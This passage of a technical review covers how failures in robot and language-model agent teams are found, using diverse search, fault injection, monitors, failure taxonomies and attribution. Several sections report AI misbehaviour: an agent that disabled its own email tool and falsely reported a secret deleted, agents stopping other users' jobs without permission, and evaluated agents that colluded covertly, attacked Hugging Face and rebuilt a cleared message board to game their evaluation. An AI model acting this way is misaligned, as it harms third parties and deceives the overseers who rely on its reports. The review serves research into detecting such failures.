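| A, random | 2° | 5 cm | 0.1 s | 12° | Pickup, together | Stored |
| B, from A | 2° | 9 cm | 0.1 s | 18° | Pickup, together | Replaces A |
| C, from B | 6° | 9 cm | 0.1 s | 10° | Doorway, together | Stored |
| D, from B | 2° | 8 cm | 0.1 s | 16° | Pickup, together | Discarded |
| E, from C | 6° | 9 cm | 0.4 s | 34° | Doorway, apart | Stored, crate tips over |

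A search that kept only the highest-scoring test would have discarded C, because C tilted the crate less than B did. But C led to E, a real failure. The cell for robots that lift apart at pickup is still empty, and we can't tell from the archive whether that behaviour is impossible or the search hasn't produced it yet.

MAP-Elites makes its changes at random. Nikolaidis's group developed a version called CMA-ME, which favours the kinds of change that have just improved the archive most. It can leave failures too soon when their scores are identical. If every run that exceeds a time limit scores 100, the first such run in a cell is a large improvement, but the next one in that cell adds nothing, so the search moves elsewhere. A later version compares each new test's score with a threshold that rises gradually. Five successive scores of 100 in an empty cell then count as improvements of 100,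 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, instead of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The search stays near a failure for a while, then moves towards cells it has visited less.

### Whether diverse searches find more faults

Mazouni and colleagues compared these methods on simulations of a walking robot, a lunar lander and a taxi. They also included MDPFuzz, an existing testing program that favours unfamiliar sequences of events. Each method had 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing:

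| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar lander | Up to +206% | Up to +152% | About the same |
| Taxi | Up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. The evidence that it finds more kinds of fault is weaker. On the lunar lander, the failures it found filled 189 per cent more cells than those found by random testing, but there was no clear difference on the other two tasks.

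Even the lander result depends on what counts as a different fault. The descriptor recorded where the lander first touched the ground. When Mazouni and colleagues compared the final positions of failed landings instead, the failures from MAP-Elites and novelty search were up to 30 per cent closer together than those from random testing. They suggest the lander touched down in many different places but then kept hitting the same edge of the landscape. If so, a designer might well count these failures as one fault.

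Novelty search was especially sensitive to the descriptor. With four descriptors for the same walking robot, it found from about 20 per cent fewer faults than random testing to about 90 per cent more. MAP-Elites found at least 11 per cent more faults than random testing with every descriptor, presumably because it also used the score.

### Failures between robots and people

Some failures happen only when both the environment and the partner are unusual. Nikolaidis gives the example of a robot arm that puts a cooking pot back on the stove after a person has emptied it. The arm works well in a user study. But in a home where the stove is far from the sink and the person forgets to empty the pot, the arm drops it because it can't hold that much weight when fully extended.

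To find such combinations, his group searches over the positions of objects and the behaviour of a simulated person. The score is high when the team performs badly. One descriptor is how strongly the robot believed a wrong guess about the person's goal. The search has to fill cells across the whole range of this descriptor, so it has to find both failures in which the robot misunderstood the person and failures in which it understood perfectly.

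In a task where a person labels packages and a robot stamps them, the search found both. In one scenario, the person moved too quickly for the robot to work out which package they wanted, and the robot went to the same one. In another, the robot guessed correctly, but the layout forced its arm to its joint limits and it had to plan again. In other layouts, the two started on different packages but ended up needing the same one, so one had to wait a long time.

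The archive also helped explain the failures. In a second task, a person steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot tried to infer the target. No run exceeded the time limit when the possible targets were far enough apart, however erratic the steering. When the targets were closer together, the robot failed in some layouts even with nearly perfect steering. The researchers used these results to change how the robot chose its movements.

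Sampling layouts at random covered much less of the archive. When many objects are placed at random, their average distance from each other is nearly always about the same, so very crowded and very spread-out scenes rarely appear. Random layouts can also be impossible, for example with a pot out of the robot's reach. For the cooking game Overcooked, the researchers trained a model on human-made layouts, searched among its outputs, and used a separate program to repair invalid kitchens with as few changes as possible. One resulting kitchen had everything in a narrow corridor next to one cook, who blocked the other's way.

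The number of cells rises quickly with the number of descriptors. If each descriptor has 20 divisions, two descriptors give 400 cells and six give 64 million. Nikolaidis also lists the realism of the simulated people as a problem for future work.

### Searching against other agents

In 2024, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues introduced MADRID, which applied MAP-Elites to a trained agent in a football simulator. They wanted to find situations that expose weaknesses in the agent's play and to test how well its skills carry over to them. Comparing the agent's result with what another strategy achieves from the same position gives such a search a better score than counting goals conceded, which could fill the archive with positions that no team could defend.

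Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) note in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that methods like MADRID search only one side of a contest and leave the other fixed. They worked on GAME, an algorithm that alternates between the two sides. It searches for varied strategies for one side against 50 fixed opponents, then selects 50 of the strategies it finds as the opponents for a new search on the other side.

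The original version of GAME chose opponents whose matches looked different. It drew each match as a single picture, and the image model CLIP converted the picture into a list of numbers used as the descriptor. Anne and colleagues instead had every candidate play all 50 previous opponents and recorded how those opponents ranked. If opponents A, B and C rank in that order against one candidate and in reverse against another, the two candidates probably test different skills. The algorithm groups candidates with similar rankings and takes the best from each group.

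The researchers compared the two ways of choosing opponents in Pong, a cat-and-mouse chase, and a team chase where two pursuers had to catch two evaders. They ran each version 20 times with the same total number of matches. In the cat-and-mouse game, the best cat won 57 per cent of its matches with ranking and 42 per cent with the original method. In the team chase, the best pursuers won 48 per cent with ranking and 38 per cent with the original method.

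Ranking also produced sets of strategies with fewer gaps. For each mouse in the final tournament, the researchers took the best result achieved by any cat in a set, then used the lowest of these results as the set's score. A result above 0.5 means that the cat caught the mouse. The typical score was 0.47 with the original method and 0.81 with ranking, high enough that every mouse was caught by at least one cat in the set.

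These games and the networks that played them are simple. Three or fewer well-chosen opponents were typically enough to beat every strategy in a set at least once. The experiments therefore can't show how well the method would work in a game with hundreds of different strategies.

### People probing language-model agents

A group of language-model agents is harder to search in this way. *FLARE* (2026) points out that the group's intended behaviour is often described only in fragments across prompts, code comments and configuration files. It also finds no work that formally defines the range of behaviours such a group can produce. Testers therefore struggle to say what counts as a failure, let alone which cells an archive should have.

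People can recognise a failure that nobody defined beforehand. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of six agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory and email account. It could run programs, change its own instructions, and talk to people and other agents on Discord.

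The researchers chose their own tests, and Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong. In one, a person who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with that person's approval it erased its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

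The test was meant to check whether the agent would reveal the secret to its owner. An automatic search for the secret in the agent's replies would probably have recorded a pass. The researchers saw a failure because the agent had disabled one of its own tools and made a false report.

The secret also had an unplanned consequence. The agent wrote about the incident on a social network for agents, and an agent from outside the laboratory then publicly accused it of stealing a password. In other cases, agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, and passed unsafe practices on to one another. There were also successes, such as agents resisting attempts at manipulation and, in one case, coordinating over suspicious requests.

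Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen. People started most of the agents' actions, and the features that let agents act on a schedule often didn't work. The exercise therefore covered how agents respond to people much better than what agents do to each other when left alone.

### Creating faults on purpose

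Fault injection deliberately introduces faults that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so that testers can watch the effects and repeat the test. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes fault injection as a standard way to test dependable systems and applies it to communication between language-model agents. A tester might delay, drop, duplicate or corrupt a message and compare the outcome with that of an undisturbed run.

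*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader list of faults for the same kind of group. These agents coordinate in ordinary language, which makes some errors hard to spot. Conventional software may reject a message in the wrong format, but an agent that receives a request for crate 17 instead of crate 71 will probably fetch crate 17.

The damage faulty agents do depends on how the group is organised. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested six systems on four tasks with agents that made deliberate mistakes.

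Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in groups where one agent directed two others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other two group structures. Letting agents challenge each other's answers and adding an agent to check messages corrected up to 96.4 per cent of the errors.

Testers still have to decide which faults to inject. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests working through a published list of 14 known failure modes, either by altering correct outputs to match them or by replaying failures from earlier trials. The list gives a clear measure of coverage, but it won't include hidden failure modes. Fault injection can still uncover one if a familiar fault has an unexpected effect downstream.

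The available tools also limit which failures testers can look for. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can disturb messages between agents, language model calls and tool calls. It doesn't yet cover faults in memory or coordination, and testers themselves have to compare the records of the runs.

### Noticing when an agent has changed

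An agent that passes its tests may fail after someone edits its instructions. Many developers now use a language model to generate new tests from those instructions. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) examined how well this works for one customer-service agent at a simulated airline. The generator wrote 90 scenarios, three for each of 30 requirements: a routine case, an unusual case and one with a difficult but harmless customer.

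Yadav then introduced seven defects, one at a time. A set of tests counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the fall was unlikely to be chance. The generated tests detected one defect, and a set of 50 tests written by people detected none.

This is largely because a defect can lower the overall pass rate by at most b/N, where N is the total number of tests and b is the number of affected tests that the agent used to pass. For example, one defect removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Only 12 of the 90 generated scenarios involved the tool, and the agent had passed 8 of those. All 8 now failed, but this could lower the pass rate by only 8.9 percentage points, which is below the threshold.

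The result was even more misleading for the human-written tests. The agent failed all three cancellation tasks it had passed before, yet its total rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because of unrelated variation between runs. When Yadav scored only the tests that involved the missing tool, the damage was clear in both sets. In repeated runs, however, even the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts at the affected human-written tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

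Another defect made the agent transfer customers to a human whether or not they needed one. On the tests written by people, the share of conversations with a transfer rose from 36 to 84 per cent. The generator organised its scenarios by requirement, customer and type of case, and no combination of these covered this behaviour. Checks of the final booking also often missed it, because an agent that does nothing passes whenever the booking should stay unchanged.

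This was a small pilot with one example of each defect. The same language model played the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three may have had the same blind spots.

### The tests have blind spots too

The main objection to all these methods is that they replace one limited search with another. The descriptor determines which behaviours count as different, the simulator determines what can happen, and the failure criterion determines which results the search keeps. A nearly full archive may make designers overconfident, since it covers only the behaviours they thought to describe.

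Each choice can hide a failure of the crate robots. If the simulator has no wet floors, no mutation will produce a test with one. If the descriptor leaves out people walking past, the archive may keep a test with an off-centre load and discard a more informative one with a person. If the robots wedge the crate against a shelf so that the height sensor reads too high, a search that scores failure by that sensor will count the run as a success. Any test in the same cell with a lower sensor reading will then replace it.

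Guided search is still useful. In its simulator, Uesato and colleagues' adversary found falls that random testing would almost certainly have missed on the same budget. But when a search stops finding failures, there may still be others that it missed.

GAME used an image model to produce descriptors instead of having designers choose them by hand, but selecting opponents by these descriptors worked about as well as selecting them at random. Two matches can look different and still test the same skill. The tournament rankings did better because they measured how opponents performed, but they can reveal only differences that affect results against the opponents in the tournament.

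Yadav proposes grouping conversations by the sequence of tools the agent uses and checking whether the sizes of the groups change. This method might have exposed the unnecessary transfers without a rule that classifies them as failures, but Yadav hasn't tested it. The method would miss an agent that uses the same tools in the same order but gives the wrong answer.

A fixed set of opponents tests only the skills needed to beat that set. GAME addresses this by changing the opponents to keep producing new challenges, much as exploiters did in AlphaStar's league. However, all the opponents still share the same rules, simulator and scoring. Even many changes of opponent can still leave a weakness, as happened with KataGo, where a newly trained attacker found one after nine rounds of attack and defence.

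Open-ended probing by people best addresses the problem of the failure criterion, because a person can decide that something is wrong after seeing it. But researchers trying to break an agent have habits too, and are more likely to try deception and impersonation than to spend two weeks giving it dull, ordinary work. They also leave no archive of the behaviours they covered, so it's hard to tell what the next group should try.

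The methods could support each other. Once a person has seen an agent disable its own email, designers can add "agent disables a tool" to the descriptors, search automatically for other ways to cause this failure, and repeat the tests after every update. Someone still has to notice the first example, which is difficult if five robots all report a successful lift and the height sensor's reading matches their reports.

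## Detecting failures from inside the system

A running team keeps producing value estimates, actions, messages and results that no test suite contains. Some of this evidence can reveal a failure that nobody described in advance. Models may disagree, a teammate may act in a way the others didn't predict, the team may do worse than a single agent would have, or a person may step in and correct the team. Each of these signals comes from a comparison, so it misses any failure that affects both sides equally.

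### Disagreement between models

Suppose designers train five value models for the crate robots on the same records, each from different random starting weights. The models estimate 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 for carrying a crate level, which the records cover well, and −7, −2, 1, 3 and 4 for tilting it steeply, which the robots have never tried. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.14 for the level carry and 4.0 for the tilt. The robots could stop and ask for help whenever the spread exceeds 1, even if nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with tilting.

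A wide spread means that the data don't settle the question, but the action may still be safe. The spread also vanishes when every model lacks the same information. If no camera registers whether a crate has an open top, all five models can predict that a slight tilt is safe, because the robots have used it hundreds of times on closed crates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a flawed representation of the world prevents an agent from learning to estimate its own uncertainty reliably.

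With language-model agents, designers can compare answers instead of value estimates, but they have to do it before the agents discuss them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's answers and the pressure to align suppressed a correct minority view. Comparing only the final answers would have shown agreement, because the disagreement was visible only in what the agents thought before the discussion.

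### When a teammate acts unexpectedly

Agents can also monitor each other through decentralised anomaly detection. Each agent judges its teammates' behaviour from its own observations, so no central program has to monitor the whole system. In 2023, Kazari, Shereen and Dán developed a version that uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to score how normal a teammate's behaviour looks.

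One simple score of this kind is surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to the action it then saw. Suppose a crate robot expects its partner to lift with probability 0.90, wait with probability 0.08 and step back with probability 0.02. If the partner behaves as expected, the average surprise is 0.38. If the partner starts stepping back half the time and lifting the other half, the average rises to 2.0. An alarm that goes off when the average exceeds 1 would catch this change even if nobody had listed "partner steps back during a lift" as a failure.

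The alarm would also go off if the partner stepped back to avoid a child, so someone still has to interpret any unexpected action. It would not go off if the robots had learned during training to wedge the crate against a shelf, because each would have learned to predict what the other does.

### Tracing a failure to its first agent

The agent that sets off the alarm may not be the one that caused the problem. If one robot's grip slips slightly, its partner may lurch to compensate and look far more abnormal than the first robot. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent where a failure starts "patient zero" and proposes a way to find it.

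Their method begins by checking whether a small change in what an agent observes would have an unusually large effect on its policy. It takes the agent's currently most likely action, a*, and defines a cost J(o) = −ln π(a* | o), where o is the observation and π the policy. It then shifts the observation by a small amount η and measures how far the new cost departs from a straight-line prediction:

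remainder = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + ∇J(o) · η ]

Here ∇J is the slope of the cost, so the remainder measures the cost's curvature. Suppose the probability p that a robot lifts rather than waits is an S-shaped (logistic) function of a single reading. The remainder is then roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so it is about 24 times larger when p is 60 per cent than when p is 99 per cent. The method records the normal range of each agent's remainder during fault-free runs and flags the first agent whose remainder goes well outside that range.

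To check whether this agent was really the source, the method uses the critic, a value model that takes in the state and every agent's action. For each pair of agents it calculates

D = gᵀ H g

where g is the slope of agent i's cost (the negative of its estimated value) with respect to agent j's action, and H is the curvature. If g is large and D is positive, small deviations by j have a growing effect on i. If D is negative, the effect tapers off. Starting from the flagged agent, the algorithm looks back over the preceding steps and adds up each teammate's abnormal behaviour at moments when D was positive. It moves to the teammate with the largest total and repeats the search from there, stopping when no one else has much influence or when it would go round in a circle.

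In one five-agent episode, the researchers disrupted agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but agent 1 triggered the alarm at step 7. Tracing the influence back led to agent 3. The links found along the way also map how the failure spread.

Shefin and colleagues simulated failures by making one agent take its worst available action. They used 500 episodes for each team size in a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, and 100 episodes of StarCraft. The agents had trained with either MADDPG or HATRPO, a method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The correction rate in the table covers only episodes in which an affected teammate triggered the alarm before the failing agent did.

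| Task | Training method | First alarm correct | Correction rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

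A random guess would be right 33 per cent of the time with three agents and 20 per cent with five. Most of the accuracy comes from the first alarm. In StarCraft with MADDPG, the first alarm was wrong in 16 per cent of episodes, but tracing back raised accuracy by only 4.2 points despite its high correction rate. Most of those errors apparently had a cause other than a teammate reacting first.

The researchers also introduced the same disruption at two moments in the same episode, once when the method rated an agent's influence on a teammate as strong and growing, and once when it rated that influence as weak. In the landmark task, the disruption caused longer instability at the strong-influence moment in 71 to 82 per cent of comparisons. In StarCraft the figures were only 55 and 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so the map of how a failure spread is less reliable there. Changes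 in team reward predicted the longer instability less well in every setting.

The method assumes that each failure starts with one agent. If five robots rely on the same faulty height sensor, the failure doesn't start with any one of them. The method also needs access to the agents' networks and a critic from which it can calculate slopes and curvatures. The tests used deliberate disruptions rather than mistakes that the agents had learned.

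### Learning from a person's corrections

When the agents all lack the same feature, the missing information has to come from outside. Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a way to learn where an agent's representation leaves out something important, using an overseer who can see the real situation. The overseer, who can be a person or an agent with better sensors, can either demonstrate the task or let the agent act and correct it when it does something unacceptable.

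Corrections are easier to interpret than demonstrations, because a single correction is enough to mark a situation as a blind spot. In a demonstration, the overseer may choose a different action even when the agent's choice would have been fine, so the method estimates how often such harmless differences occur. Suppose 10 per cent of situations are blind spots, and the overseer acts differently from the agent 60 per cent of the time in a blind spot and 20 per cent of the time elsewhere. If the two differ on three of four occasions in one situation, the probability that it is a blind spot rises from 10 to 60 per cent.

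Nobody knows these rates at the start, so the algorithm guesses which situations are blind spots, uses the guesses to estimate the rates, then uses the rates to improve the guesses, and repeats. A classifier then learns to predict blind spots in situations the overseer never visited. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers train the classifier on extra copies of the blind-spot examples, then adjust its threshold to restore the true proportion of blind spots.

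The prediction works only if the missing feature correlates with something the agent can observe. A car that can't recognise an ambulance may still notice a large vehicle in an unusual colour. If open and closed crates look identical to the robots and turn up in the same places, the classifier can at most learn to flag all of them as suspect.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested single agents with a simulated overseer in two simple video games. In one, the agent flies a bird between pipes. Flying high is dangerous near copper pipes, but the agent can't see what a pipe is made of. The table shows the results with an overseer who objected only to serious mistakes. The agent asked for help wherever it predicted a blind spot.

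| How the agent decided when to ask | Reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with the overseer reviewing each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |

Reviewing the demonstrations made things worse because a competent overseer flies low from the start and never gets close to the danger. Where the overseer's path differed from the agent's, the agent's choice was still acceptable, so the review marked those points as safe. The agent then flew high without asking. Corrections cover the places where the agent goes wrong, but even with them the agent scored far lower than it did by always asking.

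### How researchers built a list of language-model failures

Records of language-model teams are easier to read than numerical policies, so researchers have tried to classify the failures they contain. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the best-known list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They closely analysed 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, and developed the categories from them with the help of expert annotators.

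MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. Some come from the system's design, such as an agent disobeying the task specification. Others arise between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring a teammate's input. The rest are failures of checking, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

Annotators applied these labels consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

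κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94 per cent of the time. Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels, which made it practical to label far more traces than people could read. *Aegis* (2025) gives the model's agreement with people as 0.77. The public dataset contains 1,642 annotated traces from seven frameworks, according to *ToMAS* (2026).

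### Why a fixed list misses new failures

High agreement between annotators shows that they can apply the labels consistently, but it doesn't show whether the list of labels is complete. If a team fails in a new way, each annotator has to choose the nearest label or none, and two annotators can agree on a label that doesn't capture what was new.

A list of failure types also depends on the systems it was drawn from. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failures of three systems and found little overlap. Incorrect code accounted for 48 per cent of failures in one system and 46 per cent in another, but never occurred in the third, where the most common failure was missing a critical trace.

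*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with a broader list of 65 failure types, drawn from research papers and developers' GitHub reports. Of the GitHub failures, 63 per cent were of types with no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers examined 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, although the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. The broader list covers all of MAST's failure modes, but MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

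Some of the gaps in MAST come from the way agents now work. MAST was based on teams that had a shared workspace and a program directing them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that keep their information private and found failures without a MAST equivalent, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) looked for an error that can occur when agents read and change the same data at overlapping times. It found no cases in 600 of the MAST traces because they lacked the conditions for that error, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed it.

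Even a familiar failure label can be a poor alarm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents investigating technical problems. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94 per cent of failed runs and 50 per cent of successful ones. An operator who intervened whenever this label appeared would interrupt half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs.

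### Identifying the responsible agent and step

To repair a system, designers need to know where a failure occurred as well as its type. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 language-model systems. The task is to read the log of a failed run and name the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

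A mistake is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. Taken literally, this definition could make a trivial early slip decisive, because the later steps would be corrected too. The three expert annotators therefore had to judge which mistakes were serious. They spent about 84 hours on the work, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial answers.

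The researchers tried giving a language model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. On logs from a mature, hand-built system, the best accuracy for the step was 8.8 per cent. These figures date from 2025, when the strongest judges included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and current models may do better.

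Even a better model couldn't resolve every case. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which step caused the failure if they have different strategies in mind for the task. It therefore keeps each annotator's explanation instead of forcing a single answer. Who&When also assumes that only one agent acts at a time, which excludes failures like the lone lift, where the mistake is the combination of two simultaneous actions.

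Shefin and colleagues achieved far higher accuracy, but they created each failure themselves, in a team of three or five, and could inspect the agents' networks, so their result doesn't show that robot failures are easier to trace in general. *Aegis* also creates failures deliberately, injecting MAST's 14 error modes into runs by language-model teams to produce 9,533 labelled examples. This gives attribution programs much more training data with known answers, but only for the kinds of error already on MAST's list.

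### Comparing the team with one agent

A team can detect a loss without a list of failures if it knows what a simpler system would have achieved. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents with a simpler system, a single coordinator that receives every user's request. In the teams, each agent serves one user and can message the other agents. The users' requests compete for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

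The 77 scenarios covered four environments, and the table shows results for two models in three of them. The figures for the computing budget and the software queue are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Environment | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
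|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. Without the baseline, a designer who saw a software team achieve 81 per cent might have blamed the task's difficulty for the shortfall.

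The comparison shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the problem, so Paliskara and colleagues then read the records. In the computing environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Among the personal assistants, users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in many cases that agent ordered without first reading the message.

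They tested this last explanation by rerunning failed episodes. When the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns. They also honoured it in 46 per cent of reruns with no change, so the block accounted for only about 27 of the 73 points.

Dividing the work caused only some of the losses. In the clinic, agents often had all the facts they needed but offered the urgent patient a later appointment or other advice instead of displacing a routine patient. When instructed to book the urgent patient the same day and act on information from other callers, the Opus 5 team improved to 95.3 per cent, above its coordinator. A score below a simple baseline is therefore a warning sign, but a team may be able to do better than the baseline.

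The choice of baseline matters too. The coordinator baseline sees every request together, which users with private information may not allow. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* compared each team with its most knowledgeable member instead, and found that teams almost never matched that member. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) kept prompts, tools and computing budgets constant across 260 configurations to separate the effects of teamwork from those of extra computation.

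A team can also beat the baseline by behaving worse. In the computing environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode, and episodes with this interference usually scored higher than those without it. Anthropic found the same pattern in simulated consultancies and software firms, where teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. Anyone comparing only scores would have counted these teams as improvements.

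In live use, designers can't run every job twice, but they can send a random share of jobs to a single agent and compare the results with the team's. This won't reveal errors from a faulty height sensor that both the team and the single agent rely on.

### Two monitors with the same errors

Designers often add a second monitor and take comfort when the two agree. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If the misses have correlation ρ, the probability is

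P(both miss) = m² + ρ m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each monitor. At ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 failures, the pair misses 55 instead of 10. At ρ = 1, it misses 100, and the second monitor adds nothing.

Correlation also makes silence from both monitors weaker evidence that a run succeeded. Suppose 5 per cent of runs fail and neither monitor raises false alarms. If one monitor stays silent, the chance that the run failed is 0.52 per cent. If a second monitor also stays silent, that chance falls to 0.05 per cent when the monitors' misses are independent, but only to 0.29 per cent when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

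Adding monitors doesn't reveal failures that all of them miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that a system that has to pick one of its models' answers can't be more accurate than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If ten monitors all miss the same 5 per cent of failures, no way of choosing among their verdicts will find those failures.

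Monitors that run on the same model as the agents are especially likely to share their errors, just as copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from a different family. Different models can still overlook the same thing, so designers need to take failures found in some other way and measure how often the monitors miss the same ones.

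People are one such source. In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 1,828 traces for implicit failures. Two people checked 45 of these traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Both people independently found five of these failures, but only one person found each of the other 16, so having a second reader was useful.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

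The attack, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 11–13 July, was discovered outside the company. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring systems for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. The incident therefore shows what agents can do together unobserved, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI's usual monitors would have missed the attack.

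Accounts of the agents' aim differ. Anderson, writing while outside investigations were still under way, describes the group as focused on getting the answers to its evaluations. METR instead judged in its August report that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Anderson also notes that some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it, and that no public evidence shows any agent trying to stop or report the others. But how much the agents influenced each other is unclear. Those that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged behaviour that had begun without it.

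Hammond and colleagues had warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop capabilities or goals that no single member has. But the evaluation treated the agents as separate, and Anderson argues that tests of single agents can't show how a larger group will develop. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Counting the messages between agents could have revealed the problem without anyone having to predict an attack on Hugging Face, because isolated agents should exchange none.

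## Estimating the failures that have not been seen

Suppose the crate robots complete 1,000 test runs and nobody notices a failure. Their designers still want to know how often the robots will fail in use, and how many kinds of failure the tests missed. Statistics can answer part of this, as long as the robots keep meeting the same mix of situations as in the tests.

### After 1,000 clean runs

Let p be the chance that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The designers can therefore look for the failure rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

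(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n runs without a failure give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the limit is 0.3 per cent, so the record is compatible with a rate of 3,000 failures per million runs. For 99 per cent confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. A car manufacturer that wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles needs 300 million miles without a crash.

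The runs in a test are often not all independent. If the robots complete 100 runs in each of ten warehouse layouts, and only the layout determines whether they fail, the 1,000 runs count as only ten independent trials. The upper limit on the share of layouts that cause failures is then 26 per cent.

### Types that turn up only once

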